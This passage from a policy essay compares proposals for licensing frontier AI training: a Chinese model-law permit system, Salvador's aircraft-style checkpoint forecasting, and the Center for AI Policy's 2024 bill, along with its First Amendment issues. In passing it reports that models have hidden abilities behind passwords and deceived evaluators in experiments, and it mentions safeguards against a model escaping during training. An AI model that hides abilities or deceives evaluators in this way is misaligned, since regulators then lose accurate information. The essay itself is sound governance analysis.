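The permit conditions are much more detailed. An applicant must be an organization established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It needs:

- specialists in quality control, safety, human supervision and legal compliance
- systems for quality management, data security and ethics review
- technical measures to keep the AI safe and controllable
- an emergency plan suited to the risks
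- suitable premises, facilities and funding

The AI office would check the paperwork within 10 working days and decide within 45 days of accepting the application, with a possible 10-day extension. It would have to explain any refusal in writing. If a developer had broken the law and had a major security incident, or repeated incidents or penalties, the office could suspend its permit, and revoke it if the problems continued. Each permit would specify its duration and scope. A developer would have to apply again if it went beyond that scope, or if technical improvements or new uses changed the risks.

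Most of these conditions concern the organization, so officials could check them before training begins. The application must also include a security assessment report, which could assess only the plan if the system had not yet been built. A separate article requires security testing before the AI goes into use. The Chinese draft is thus close to the development license in the 2023 paper, but it adds a nationality rule that would bar foreign applicants.

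The academy's researchers issued version 1.1 in September 2023, according to the American law firm Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). A larger group published version 2.0 in April 2024. Its members came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). The timing looked promising because China's State Council planned to submit an official AI bill to the legislature that year, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* kept the negative list, but as of December 2026 China does not appear to have passed a general AI law or adopted the permit system.

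Drafts by Chinese scholars sometimes shape legislation and sometimes have little effect. The privacy law that took effect in 2021 kept little of a draft that scholars wrote in 2005. China already requires an ethics review for a list of high-risk research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains that the list covers AI able to mobilize public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems. Institutions are mainly responsible for reviewing their own work, and outside experts also review high-risk cases, so the requirement falls well short of a state permit.

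### Could a government run such a system?

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a Stanford-based group, asked in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) whether the technical methods needed for licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing exist, and whether public bodies could apply them. They concluded that the obstacles might make it nearly impossible for licensing to reduce the risks from general-purpose models.

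Guha and colleagues first ask whether a licensing rule would address the harm. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training got chatbots to suggest potential pandemic viruses and explain how to make them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and argue that inspecting laboratories might do more good than restricting models. Anderljung and colleagues accept the same test, counting an ability as dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could already do. The two groups therefore disagree about the evidence, and a comparison with an early ChatGPT is a poor guide to 2026 models.

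Another objection is that standards are hard to set for general-purpose models. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars crash, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. This is a serious problem for anyone approving a finished model. It matters less for a development license based on security, because protecting a model's weights is the same job whatever the model is for.

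Guha and colleagues also ask when an update is large enough to need a new license. The Chinese draft would require a new application whenever technical improvements changed the risks, so someone would have to judge whether each improvement had done so. During a training run the question could come up every week, as engineers change the data or add a stage of reinforcement learning. The Food and Drug Administration has begun to explore a partial solution for medical devices that use AI, in which the original approval also covers specified later changes. A training license could similarly list the changes a developer may make without applying again, though Guha and colleagues caution that the agency's methods may not suit frontier models.

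That agency had approved 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024, which shows that licensing AI products is possible. However, each device had a defined medical purpose, and the agency had decades of experience in reviewing such products. Its drug reviews suggest that faster approval carries risks. The median review time fell from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to about 10 months for standard applications in 2018, and researchers suspect that the agency saved time by accepting weaker evidence. The Chinese scholars' 45 days would be far shorter than either. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the same research, estimated that setting up an agency, criteria and tests would take "months, if not years". That delay is a reason to start before the need is urgent, and three years have already passed since the estimate.

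An American licensor would also face legal limits. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines model licensing and finds that the First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation. The licensor would also need proper authority for its decisions and have to defend them under administrative law.

The number of applications is harder to predict. Guha and colleagues expect it to grow as smaller models catch up with large ones, which could overwhelm the licensor. One of their examples, Alpaca, is an imitation that fell short of the original, according to the 2023 paper, but their broader point about smaller models stands. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold over time to keep up with better algorithms. This would keep dangerous models within the system but send the licensor more and more applications.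 Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it covers only the few largest runs. The workload would then stay small, but a model considered too dangerous to train without permission one year might need no permission a few years later.

Guha and colleagues also expect evasion. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit. Developers could also train abroad. Anderljung and colleagues, who raise the same danger, suggest applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, since companies will want to keep their customers. That works for a deployment license, but it would not prevent a training run abroad or give the regulator any say over a model that its developer kept for internal use. Belfield would address this by barring exports of advanced chips to countries without certified regulation of their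 own, which requires the chip-making countries to act together.

Both papers warn that licensing could concentrate power in a few companies, a concern that the AI researcher Jeremy Howard pressed in a reply to the 2023 paper. Guha and colleagues would begin with compulsory and voluntary reports of AI incidents and with independent audits, which need fewer government experts than licensing does. They also suggest supervised trials of new products before any licensing system starts. Incident reports would help a licensor learn which precautions matter, but they arrive after something has gone wrong. Anderljung and colleagues want licensing for harms too severe to repair afterwards.

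*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, recommends that governments first supervise developers closely and require them to follow broad principles, such as keeping frontier systems safe and secure, then add detailed rules as officials gain experience. The recommendation assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing precise rules for it. Applied to licensing, it would let a government start before standards are complete, but applicants would have little idea what would satisfy the licensor, and officials would have wide discretion to refuse them.

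## A training authorization modeled on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe*, an August 2024 paper by Cole Salvador, then an undergraduate at Harvard, sets out a full licensing procedure, including what an application must contain. It borrows most of the steps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new types of aircraft, and a few from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

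Like Smith, Salvador wants approval before training partly because a thief could steal the model before its release. He accepts that a first version of the system might cover only releases, and that a government could add training approval later, once models become more tempting targets.

### Five phases and a review board

Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration within the Department of Energy, though he thinks the procedure would work equally well at another agency. It would oversee any model a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. He took this threshold from the 2023 executive order, and no known model had reached it when he wrote. The agency could also oversee a smaller run if the design was unusual or the developer expected unusual abilities.

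| Phase | What happens | What ends the phase |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer discusses its plans informally with the agency | A report of the planned computation |
| Before training | The developer applies, and the agency checks the application | The Training Authorization |
| Training | The agency monitors the run while both sides plan the safety tests | A list of requirements, a test plan and the final model |
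| Showing compliance | The developer runs the tests, and the agency repeats some of them | Permission to deploy, with conditions |
| After deployment | The developer reports incidents, and the agency inspects | Nothing, unless the agency revokes its permission |

The developer needs the agency's approval to move from one phase to the next, which makes four approvals in all. Salvador writes that every phase ends with one, but the last phase continues for as long as the model is in use.

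For most projects of this size, a review board would include independent machine-learning experts, senior agency officials and any consultants it requested. The board would decide how closely to supervise the project after considering the developer's experience, the novelty of the design and the planned release date. It would then accept or reject the developer's documents at each gate. The two sides would start negotiating a timetable during the first phase, but Salvador sets no deadline for the board's decision on whether training may begin.

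### The application to train

The agency would base its decision solely on a Training Authorization Application, which has five parts. The first describes the model's architecture, its training data and how the developer plans to deploy it. The second is a timeline that specifies the number of operations and divides them among pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Salvador thinks developers can work this out beforehand. The post-training plan may be harder to keep to, since developers adjust it as they test.

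The third part is a forecast of how the model will score on particular tests at several checkpoints, with a tolerance range for each prediction. The developer has to support the predictions with evidence such as scaling laws, the results of earlier models and the expected benefit of design changes. The agency would examine this part most closely and would probably reject an application if it could not confirm that the reasoning was sound. A developer with a very novel model might get wide ranges at first and refine them during the run. Salvador admits in a footnote that his suggested method for predicting abilities from scaling laws may miss abilities that emerge later.

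The fourth part covers safety measures during the run. The developer might run tests that need few resources very often and the full set at regular intervals. As a buffer, its precautions must work for a model somewhat more capable than forecast. Salvador took this idea from the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023.

The last part is site security. The agency could certify a data center for one project, or approve it in advance for models up to a certain level, depending on whether the site could keep out only ordinary criminals or also a foreign state. A model forecast to be more dangerous would need a more secure site. Similar rules would apply anywhere the developer stores the model or the credentials for accessing it.

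The agency could use the application to determine how much protection the run needs. The application would be less useful for deciding whether to allow the run at all, because Salvador never specifies how alarming a forecast must be for the board to refuse permission regardless of safeguards. He implies that some forecasts would fail but leaves the standard to the board.

### When the model beats the forecast

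During the run, the developer tests each checkpoint and compares the scores with its ranges. It first has to draw out what the model can do, for example by fine-tuning a copy, because a partly trained model may fail at tasks it could manage with a little more training. Inspectors check that the developer is following the approved plan.

If a score falls outside its predicted range, the developer must revise its forecasts for the rest of the run. Salvador does not require an explanation, because a developer that understood the new ability would probably have predicted it. The developer can restore the agency's confidence by getting its next predictions right or by showing that the ability is not a major concern.

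If the revised forecast ends well above the original, the developer has to strengthen its safety and security measures. The board may also pause the run in extreme cases, or if it would probably have rejected an application containing the new forecast. Salvador's example of an extreme case is a model that matches the best in existence after a third of its training and looks likely to improve a lot more.

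Here is an invented example. A developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and predicts that the model will score 40–50 percent on a test of hacking skill one third of the way through. The board approves safeguards that, with the buffer, are adequate for a model scoring up to 80 percent. At the first checkpoint the model scores 62 percent, which is 12 points above the top of the range and 17 above its midpoint. That one result fits at least two new forecasts:

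| Point in the run | Original forecast | If the 17-point lead lasts | If progress levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 40–50% | 62% (measured) | 62% (measured) |
| Two thirds | 55–65% | 72–82% | 62–70% |
| End | 65–75% | 82–92% | 65–75% |

If progress levels off, the approved safeguards are enough and the run can continue. If the lead lasts, the model could pass 80 percent by the second checkpoint, so the developer would have to tighten security before then, perhaps by moving the run to a better-protected data center. The board could pause the run in the meantime if it would have rejected a forecast of 82–92 percent with the existing security. It would have a second reason to pause if the best existing model scored only 60 percent, since the new model would have overtaken it with two thirds of its training left.

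The developer writes the revised forecast and has an interest in predicting that progress will level off. The score at the second checkpoint would help show which forecast is right, since 66 percent would fit the lower one and 81 percent the higher one. But if the board waited for a score of 81 percent before intervening, it would already have let the developer train a model too capable for its safeguards.

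Salvador relies on self-interest to keep the developer honest in its original forecast. A developer that predicts too much has to pay for safeguards it does not need, and one that predicts too little risks a pause or closer scrutiny. A pause would be expensive because it could leave tens of thousands of chips idle.

A developer could avoid this by asking for a wide range. If the developer in the example had predicted 30–70 percent, a score of 62 would have triggered nothing. The agency could discourage this by requiring safeguards that match the top of the range. Because the developer runs the checkpoint tests itself, it could also keep its scores down by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. Salvador would have the agency repeat a sample of the tests on the finished model, and the agency could do the same at checkpoints. Even an honest developer's forecasts are limited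 by the available methods, and the record of past runs is the best guide to how accurate those methods are.

### What aircraft and drug regulators can examine

The FAA's requirements are specific. Once a twin-engine airliner is 400 feet above the takeoff surface, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. Its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Engineers and test pilots can check both on a real aircraft. When a design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions. The Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Salvador wants requirements for AI that are just as easy to test, but he leaves others to write nearly all of them. He suggests that early versions might have to rely more on general principles.

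The FAA applies these requirements when deciding whether to approve a finished design. It supervises the building of a prototype less closely than the agency Salvador proposes would supervise a training run, and he describes checkpoint estimates as an original idea. The FAA's experience therefore much more strongly supports his procedure for releasing a model than his procedure for authorizing training.

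The FAA's oversight of commercial rocket launches is a closer precedent, though Salvador mentions it only to show how precise a rule can be. The expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast must not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. The operator forecasts this number before the launch. But engineers can calculate where debris will fall, and Salvador thinks it would be unreasonable to expect similar precision for AI.

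The FDA also gives permission at an early stage, before a company tests a drug on people, and has up to 30 days to review the plan for each phase of the trials. The company has already tested the drug for toxicity in the laboratory and on animals. An AI developer could offer results from smaller versions of its model, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, but a large model may develop abilities that the smaller ones lack. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, as two senators did in 2023, and notes that a reactor needs a permit before construction and a license before it runs. Nuclear regulators have a design to study before construction begins.

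Aviation regulators have had trouble with AI in their own industry. *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025), a survey that discusses the FAA's roadmap for AI safety, lists the lack of robust ways to certify continually changing AI as one of the critical gaps. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains that engineers can check conventional aircraft software against exact requirements, whereas a neural network works by statistical inference. Salvador argues that AI development already falls into phases like those of aircraft development, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes machine learning's repeated revisions as a mismatch with the fixed phases and heavy documentation of aviation standards. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) concludes that aviation's structural requirements could carry over to the documents that govern an AI system's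 behavior, but not to the system itself.

The FAA's process can also fail when an applicant hides what it knows. Salvador writes that Boeing obtained an exemption from one requirement for the 737 MAX and, during certification, concealed that it knew of unsafe systems. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over the fraud. An AI developer would find it easier to mislead a regulator because outsiders understand AI systems less well than aircraft.

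### Where the drug model fits and where it fails

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the comparison with drugs in more depth. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and argue that each strengthens the other. The regulator can enforce its testing rules because it needs the results to make a decision. Companies run more tests than they otherwise would because the regulator is usually harder to convince than their own managers. Drug companies also have a strong reason to behave well, since their profits depend on getting future products approved.

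That last incentive might work even better on AI developers. Their models become outdated within about a year, so Salvador expects a company caught cheating to fall behind while it waits for its next approval. He suggests that Boeing may have been willing to take the risk because it needs approval for a new design less often.

Other conditions that make drug regulation work are missing for AI. A drug is an identifiable molecule, and thousands of patients take the same one. AI models keep changing, so regulators would have to decide when an update needs a new license, a question Guha and colleagues raised. The changes also make it hard to tell whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. Drug regulators also know where to look for most of the danger. They can measure liver damage, for example, and estimate its probability from large trials. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that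 anyone can yet assign probabilities to many of the harms from AI, and they expect some harms that nobody has imagined. They draw this warning from finance, where stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

A drug regulator can also see what companies are doing. The FDA has a record of every drug under study in the United States, and a company would struggle to sell a secret one to insured patients. AI developers keep much of their testing private and may not record all of it. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. They think regulators could detect very large training runs through data centers, but small laboratories or developers abroad might go undetected. Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. One study found that five years after the FDA approved a group of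 drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

The comparison with drugs gives one reason to control AI earlier in its development. A drug that fails its trials usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask, without answering, whether a large training run or the operation of a large data center should need approval too.

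Carpenter and Ezell also stress that they have not shown approval regulation for AI to be impossible. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to inspect products and remove them from the market. It added review before sale in the 1930s and, in 1962, required proof that a drug works. AI regulators could learn in the same gradual way from reporting rules and better tests. They acknowledge that waiting is risky because the worst harms might be hard to recover from.

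In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said future models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, objected that a drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, while a language model can respond to an almost infinite range of inputs. He noted that developers cannot eliminate false answers from their own models and concluded that a government certificate would give a false sense of security.

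Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) accepts much of this but makes an exception for hacking. A model either exploits a software flaw or fails to, so officials can measure the ability and set a threshold. The executive order that President Trump signed in June told agencies to develop such a benchmark, though it stated that nothing in it authorized compulsory licensing. The exception answers Lyons well when a model is ready to test. In the invented example, such a benchmark would make the 62 percent score trustworthy, but the board still would not know how the model will score at the end of the run.

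### The problems Salvador concedes

Salvador grades a dozen difficulties with his plan and calls five of them "deep", meaning that the system would need significant further work to succeed. He considers secret training runs a shallow problem because they need so much hardware. He also considers the burden on small firms shallow, and would relieve it with subsidies.

The first deep problem is unauthorized use. A developer could copy a model as soon as the run ended and use it inside the company, or get one model certified and deploy another. Researchers have shown that a model can hide its abilities until someone enters a password. Salvador suggests technical checks on which model the run produced, and rewards and protection for whistleblowers. He points out that an employee revealed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests in 2015. Approval before training would help, since the agency would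 at least know that the model existed.

The next two problems are writing a complete list of safety requirements and devising a reliable test for each. The FAA requires a way for flight attendants to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated, a rule that exists only because someone thought of that emergency. With AI, officials might overlook a danger, or a model might meet every requirement separately and still fail when several things go wrong together. Test results may also be misleading, because language models have deceived evaluators in some experiments.

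The fourth is the compute threshold. Salvador cites a forecast that training a model with the abilities implied by 10^26 FLOP, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. At those prices, it would become much harder within a few years to combine full coverage with a manageable workload, a conflict over which Anderljung and Belfield already differ.

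The fifth is delay. Salvador believes that no developer's lead lasts longer than a year, so a slow agency could cause the United States to lose its advantage over China. He would save time by planning the release tests while the model trains, but that would not shorten the wait before training. Mark and Scher also worry that the rulemaking procedures American agencies must follow may be too slow for AI.

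The five obstacles Salvador sees to his plan do not include the risk that the forecasts will be wrong, though he recommends research into whether checkpoint estimates are reliable. The problems of proof concern the finished model, which officials can at least test. If the checkpoint estimates turned out to be poor, the agency would have little basis for choosing a security level in advance.

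## The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, released the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on April 9, 2024, four months before Salvador published his procedure. The group had asked for clearer criteria when it reviewed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Its bill, which includes capability forecasts, is model legislation that members of Congress can copy or adapt. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risks fully, so the government must monitor frontier systems and be ready to step in quickly. The bill corresponds to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024).

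The 2024 bill would have required permission to train a model as well as to release it. A year later the center rewrote the bill, and the new version no longer seems to require permission for training.

### Which systems would need permission

In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the 2024 bill clause by clause. The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its head, subject to Senate confirmation. The agency could hire quickly and pay many of its staff 150 percent of normal base pay, and strict rules would bar senior officials from having conflicts of interest. The bill would sort AI systems into four tiers.

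| Tier | Systems in it | The developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Medium concern | At first, those at or above 10^24 FLOP that do not belong in a higher tier | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
| High concern | Those with an ability that could pose major security risks, or with abilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
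| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

The threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of the one in the 2023 executive order and, on Belfield's figures, about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Mowshowitz thought it too low, but a developer that crosses it would only have to register, not wait for approval. The developer would have to report who is training the system, where, for what purpose, the maximum computation to be used, and the system's final scores on benchmarks that the agency selects. Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for scores before the run starts, and the clause makes sense only if the developer is supposed to predict them.

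Monthly tests would then show whether the system still belonged in the medium tier. If it scored 80 percent on any of the listed benchmarks, it would be of high concern, and the developer would have to report the result and stop training, even though the run had not needed permission to begin. The center had earlier favored a very broad definition of frontier AI because it is hard to predict a model's exact capabilities before training. With tiers, the agency could use test results to correct a wrong prediction.

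A month is a long time between tests, however. A company with 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at the speed the European Commission assumes, would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours. In 30 days it could carry out roughly as much computation as GPT-4's entire training:

16,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Tests after every fixed amount of computation would follow a large run more closely.

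The high tier poses a different problem because its definition depends on what a system can do, which a developer cannot be sure of before training. A company trying to match the best existing model would know it is working near the frontier and should apply, but one with a smaller run and an unusually good algorithm might honestly register the run as medium-concern. The agency would then have to rely on the monthly tests.

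### The four permits

The developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. Smith's analysis suggests that a government could step in at these same four points. Each permit would be narrow, and a substantial change would require a new application.

| Permit | What it covers | What the agency would consider |
|---|---|---|
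| Hardware | One particular collection of machines | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with the features listed in the application | The eight points below |
| Weights | One set of weights | Knowledge of who the customers are, protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a particular set of users | Evidence that the model behaves as intended, plans to trace, monitor and shut it down, and the risk that it could help with weapons, copy itself or speed up AI research |

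The legal duty depends on the word "features," which is vague. Mowshowitz asked Google's Gemini model to interpret it, and its speculative answer was that a new button for clearing the chat history might count, but a gain in efficiency would not. An efficiency gain matters far more for safety, since it can make a model more capable for the same computation. Guha and colleagues raised the same problem about updates in general, and the bill leaves it to the agency to solve.

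For a training permit, the agency would score the application on eight points:

- how fully the developer specifies the system's maximum intended capabilities
- how well it explains why a system with those capabilities would be safe
- how far it has a theory predicting how the capabilities will develop
- its plan for detecting and handling departures from the prediction, which could include a complete halt and a report to the government
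- a clear limit on computation, with a time frame and a schedule
- protection against the model escaping during training
- a plan for who, in the company and in government, will receive which information as training proceeds
- a plan for detecting attempts at unauthorized access

Officials could judge most of the second half of this list before a run starts, because it concerns budgets, security and reporting. The first half depends on forecasts, and the center itself said in 2023 that leading companies struggled to make forecasts of this kind.

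The first point covers what the developer intends the model to be able to do, which may differ from what the trained model can do. It is mainly useful for setting an upper limit. If a checkpoint shows an ability above the maximum in the application, the developer can't argue that it was planned, and the fourth point covers what should happen next. Salvador's later procedure is more exact, with predicted scores and a tolerance range for each checkpoint. The bill's rubric has no such ranges, so a developer and the agency could disagree about whether a surprising result departed from the plan.

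For every permit, the agency would consider factors including the applicant's plans for insurance and for reporting incidents, its resources and reputation, and its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". A forecasting record is more useful to an official than a theory, because the agency can compare a company's past predictions with its results. A company training its first large model would have no such record.

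### Exceptions, decisions and penalties

Applicants with specialized systems could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute complained that the agency would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons. The center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, answered in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempts weather models and other benign systems. Going by Mowshowitz's description of the clause, "exempts" is too strong, because a weather model that needed a permit would still have to file the short form.

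Mowshowitz would base the fast track on a system's underlying abilities instead of its purpose. Jules Robins, who read the bill at his request, warned that a powerful model built for one narrow task, such as predicting supply and demand, might need to learn so much about the world that it became broadly capable. An agency that had fast-tracked it as a forecasting tool would have little reason to look at it again.

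Applicants would pay a fee, though the bill sets no amount. It exempts research, fast-track and open-source projects, and promises support for small businesses. The agency could also make approval conditional on insurance, outside audits, watermarks, limits on computation, and attempts by hired experts to break into the developer's systems. Mowshowitz welcomed compulsory insurance but thought any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous.

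Three people, called "AI judges" in the bill, would decide each application. The agency would choose them at random and give them private technical experts to help. They would have 60 days, though the bill allows for the agency lacking the capacity to finish in time. A rejected applicant could go to a permanent appeals board, which could consider the application afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, because the appeals give a developer several chances to win approval when the worst mistake is to approve a dangerous run. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because the worst mistake there is to convict an innocent person. Robins praised a partial counterweight in the bill, which would give a second official in the agency legal standing to challenge a head who was not cautious enough.

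The criminal penalties could also discourage developers from applying. Training a model after the agency has refused a permit, or knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, would be a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Working on a frontier model without ever applying for a permit would be a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz pointed out that a developer who expected a refusal would be safer not applying. Deliberately lowering a benchmark score to escape scrutiny would also be a misdemeanor, which is lenient for a system whose tiers depend on developers' tests, and Mowshowitz would make it a felony.

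The bill would also give the government emergency powers in case the permits failed. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and a longer one would need Congress's approval. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier development. Reason called these powers dictatorial and reported that the administrator could shut down the industry for six months without the president's approval. Green-Lowe replied that the administrator's orders would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. A two-month shutdown could still ruin a training schedule. Mowshowitz asked what else critics would have a president do about an AI system that posed an imminent danger, and he did not consider waiting for Congress to pass a law a serious answer.

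### A score with no pass mark

Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's aims. He agreed that the government should monitor hardware, training runs and weights, that precautions should increase with a model's abilities, and that sufficiently dangerous models should need permits. He praised the rubrics as a good start, but his main objection was to how the agency would use them.

The bill lists the factors the agency should consider but not how much each is worth or what total is enough. A company could spend heavily on chips and staff, meet as many of the factors as it could and then wait for a decision, without knowing what might have earned it a permit. The reputation factor makes the result even harder to predict. As he read it, no applicant would be entitled to a permit merely for following the rules, and an official who disliked a company could find grounds to turn it down. He wanted more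 of the factors to be fixed requirements instead of items on a scorecard.

He admitted that fixed requirements have to be stricter for everyone, because a company determined to evade them will look for gaps. The rules can be lighter if officials can ask whether a company is acting in good faith, but then everything depends on the officials. Robins also saw this dependence, but concluded that the bill would work only if senior officials embraced its purpose, and that some of its checks on their power might get in the way.

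The law could easily fix half of the training permit's test by making the security measures, the computation limit and the reporting plan minimum requirements. Any company that met them would know it had passed that half. The forecasting half is harder to fix. There is no agreed standard for a good theory of how a model's capabilities will develop, so an exact pass mark would only make guesswork look precise.

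The bill tells the agency to weigh the benefits of open-source systems fairly and to make no automatic determinations about them. But a developer who publishes a model's weights can't trace, monitor or shut down the copies, and by Mowshowitz's count such a model would be bound to fail five of the eight original considerations for deployment. In his view, these considerations amount to a ban on open weights for high-concern models, and the promise of fairness conceals it.

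The other provision covers systems of extremely high concern. The agency's rules would have to take into account whether the architecture is fundamentally safe, whether mathematical proofs show that the system is reliably aligned with its makers' intentions, and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, copy itself or speed up science dangerously. Mowshowitz did not think any system in that tier could pass these tests with present methods. He accepted the implied prohibition but wanted to know where it would start, which the bill leaves to the agency.

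### Would a training permit restrain speech?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz, who quotes the statement, dismissed it as the kind of thing Cato says about most regulation. Duffield's remark is more assertion than argument, but the doctrine against prior restraint is a real obstacle to licensing AI in the United States.

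A prior restraint blocks speech or publication in advance instead of penalizing it afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints are illegal. Mark and Scher trace the rule to *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court described preventing such restraints as the chief purpose of press freedom. In 1971 the Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War. To justify such an order, the government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal court did block a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so the Supreme Court never reviewed it.

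Courts judge a licensing system by a less severe test than an outright ban on speech. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect: clear standards for approval, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. Courts require less when a rule does not depend on the content of the speech, such as a limit on when and where people may hold a rally.

This matters only if training an AI model involves speech. The leading cases concern ordinary software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a license to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court agreed that his code was speech. On appeal the Ninth Circuit also sided with him on source code, which people write and read, but Mark and Scher interpret its decision as not protecting object code, which only machines use. The case ended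 before the Supreme Court could consider it, and the Ninth Circuit's decision is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Since then the government has usually won. Courts have upheld a ban on software for breaking copy protection, the prosecution of an engineer who exported software that simulated nuclear reactors, and restrictions on files for making untraceable guns. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit upheld a rule requiring sellers of an automated trading program to register with a regulator. *Vartuli* is the most encouraging of these cases for a licensor because it concerned a duty to register before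 doing business. The judges in these cases did not agree on whether software is speech, but they agreed that the government could regulate what the software did.

From these cases Mark and Scher conclude that the algorithms developers use to train a model probably have First Amendment protection, because engineers write and discuss them, but that the model's weights probably do not, because trillions of numbers that no one can read are closer to object code. They expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model as the users' own speech, but they think approval regulation could still survive. If a court found a safety test neutral about content, the government would need only an important interest, and courts have accepted highway safety and saving energy as such interests. If the court found that the test singled out certain content, such as instructions for biological weapons,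 the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. They point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which allowed the government to stop a group from teaching designated terrorist organizations peaceful methods of resolving conflict, without having to prove that an attack was imminent.

This reasoning is plausible, but it has not been tested in a real case, and a note with the paper (Mark and Scher) calls it a starting point for future work. It also assumes a better law than the center's 2024 bill, which offers only two of the four safeguards, a deadline that the agency may miss and a route to the courts. The bill has no fixed standard for approval, and applicants have to explain why their systems would be safe before the government has to explain anything. The Supreme Court has warned that a license can become censorship when an official has "unbridled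 discretion" over it. The loose scoring that bothered Mowshowitz as policy is therefore also the feature that makes Duffield's objection hardest to answer.

The bill's drafters seem to have expected legal challenges. In one clause, they ask judges to amend any unconstitutional part instead of striking it down, so that it still reduces security risks as far as the Constitution permits. Another clause states that Congress intends to delegate broad authority, to counter the argument that an agency may not settle major questions without clear permission. Mark and Scher agree that the need for clear permission would make new legislation necessary. Under a third clause, if Congress vetoed one of the agency's rules, the agency could issue a similar one as long as it changed some important threshold or consequence by at least 20 percent. Mowshowitz, who defended much of the drafting, thought this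 clause should be removed.

Other lawyers argue that the First Amendment gives AI more protection. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, builds on a Supreme Court decision that applied the traditional protection of editorial judgment to social media companies' choices about what to show. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* stresses the public's right to receive information, regardless of what produced it. The law professor Peter Salib warns that if AI outputs count as protected speech, the safety laws most likely to avert a catastrophe would be hard to defend in court, because they have to limit what AI systems can say.

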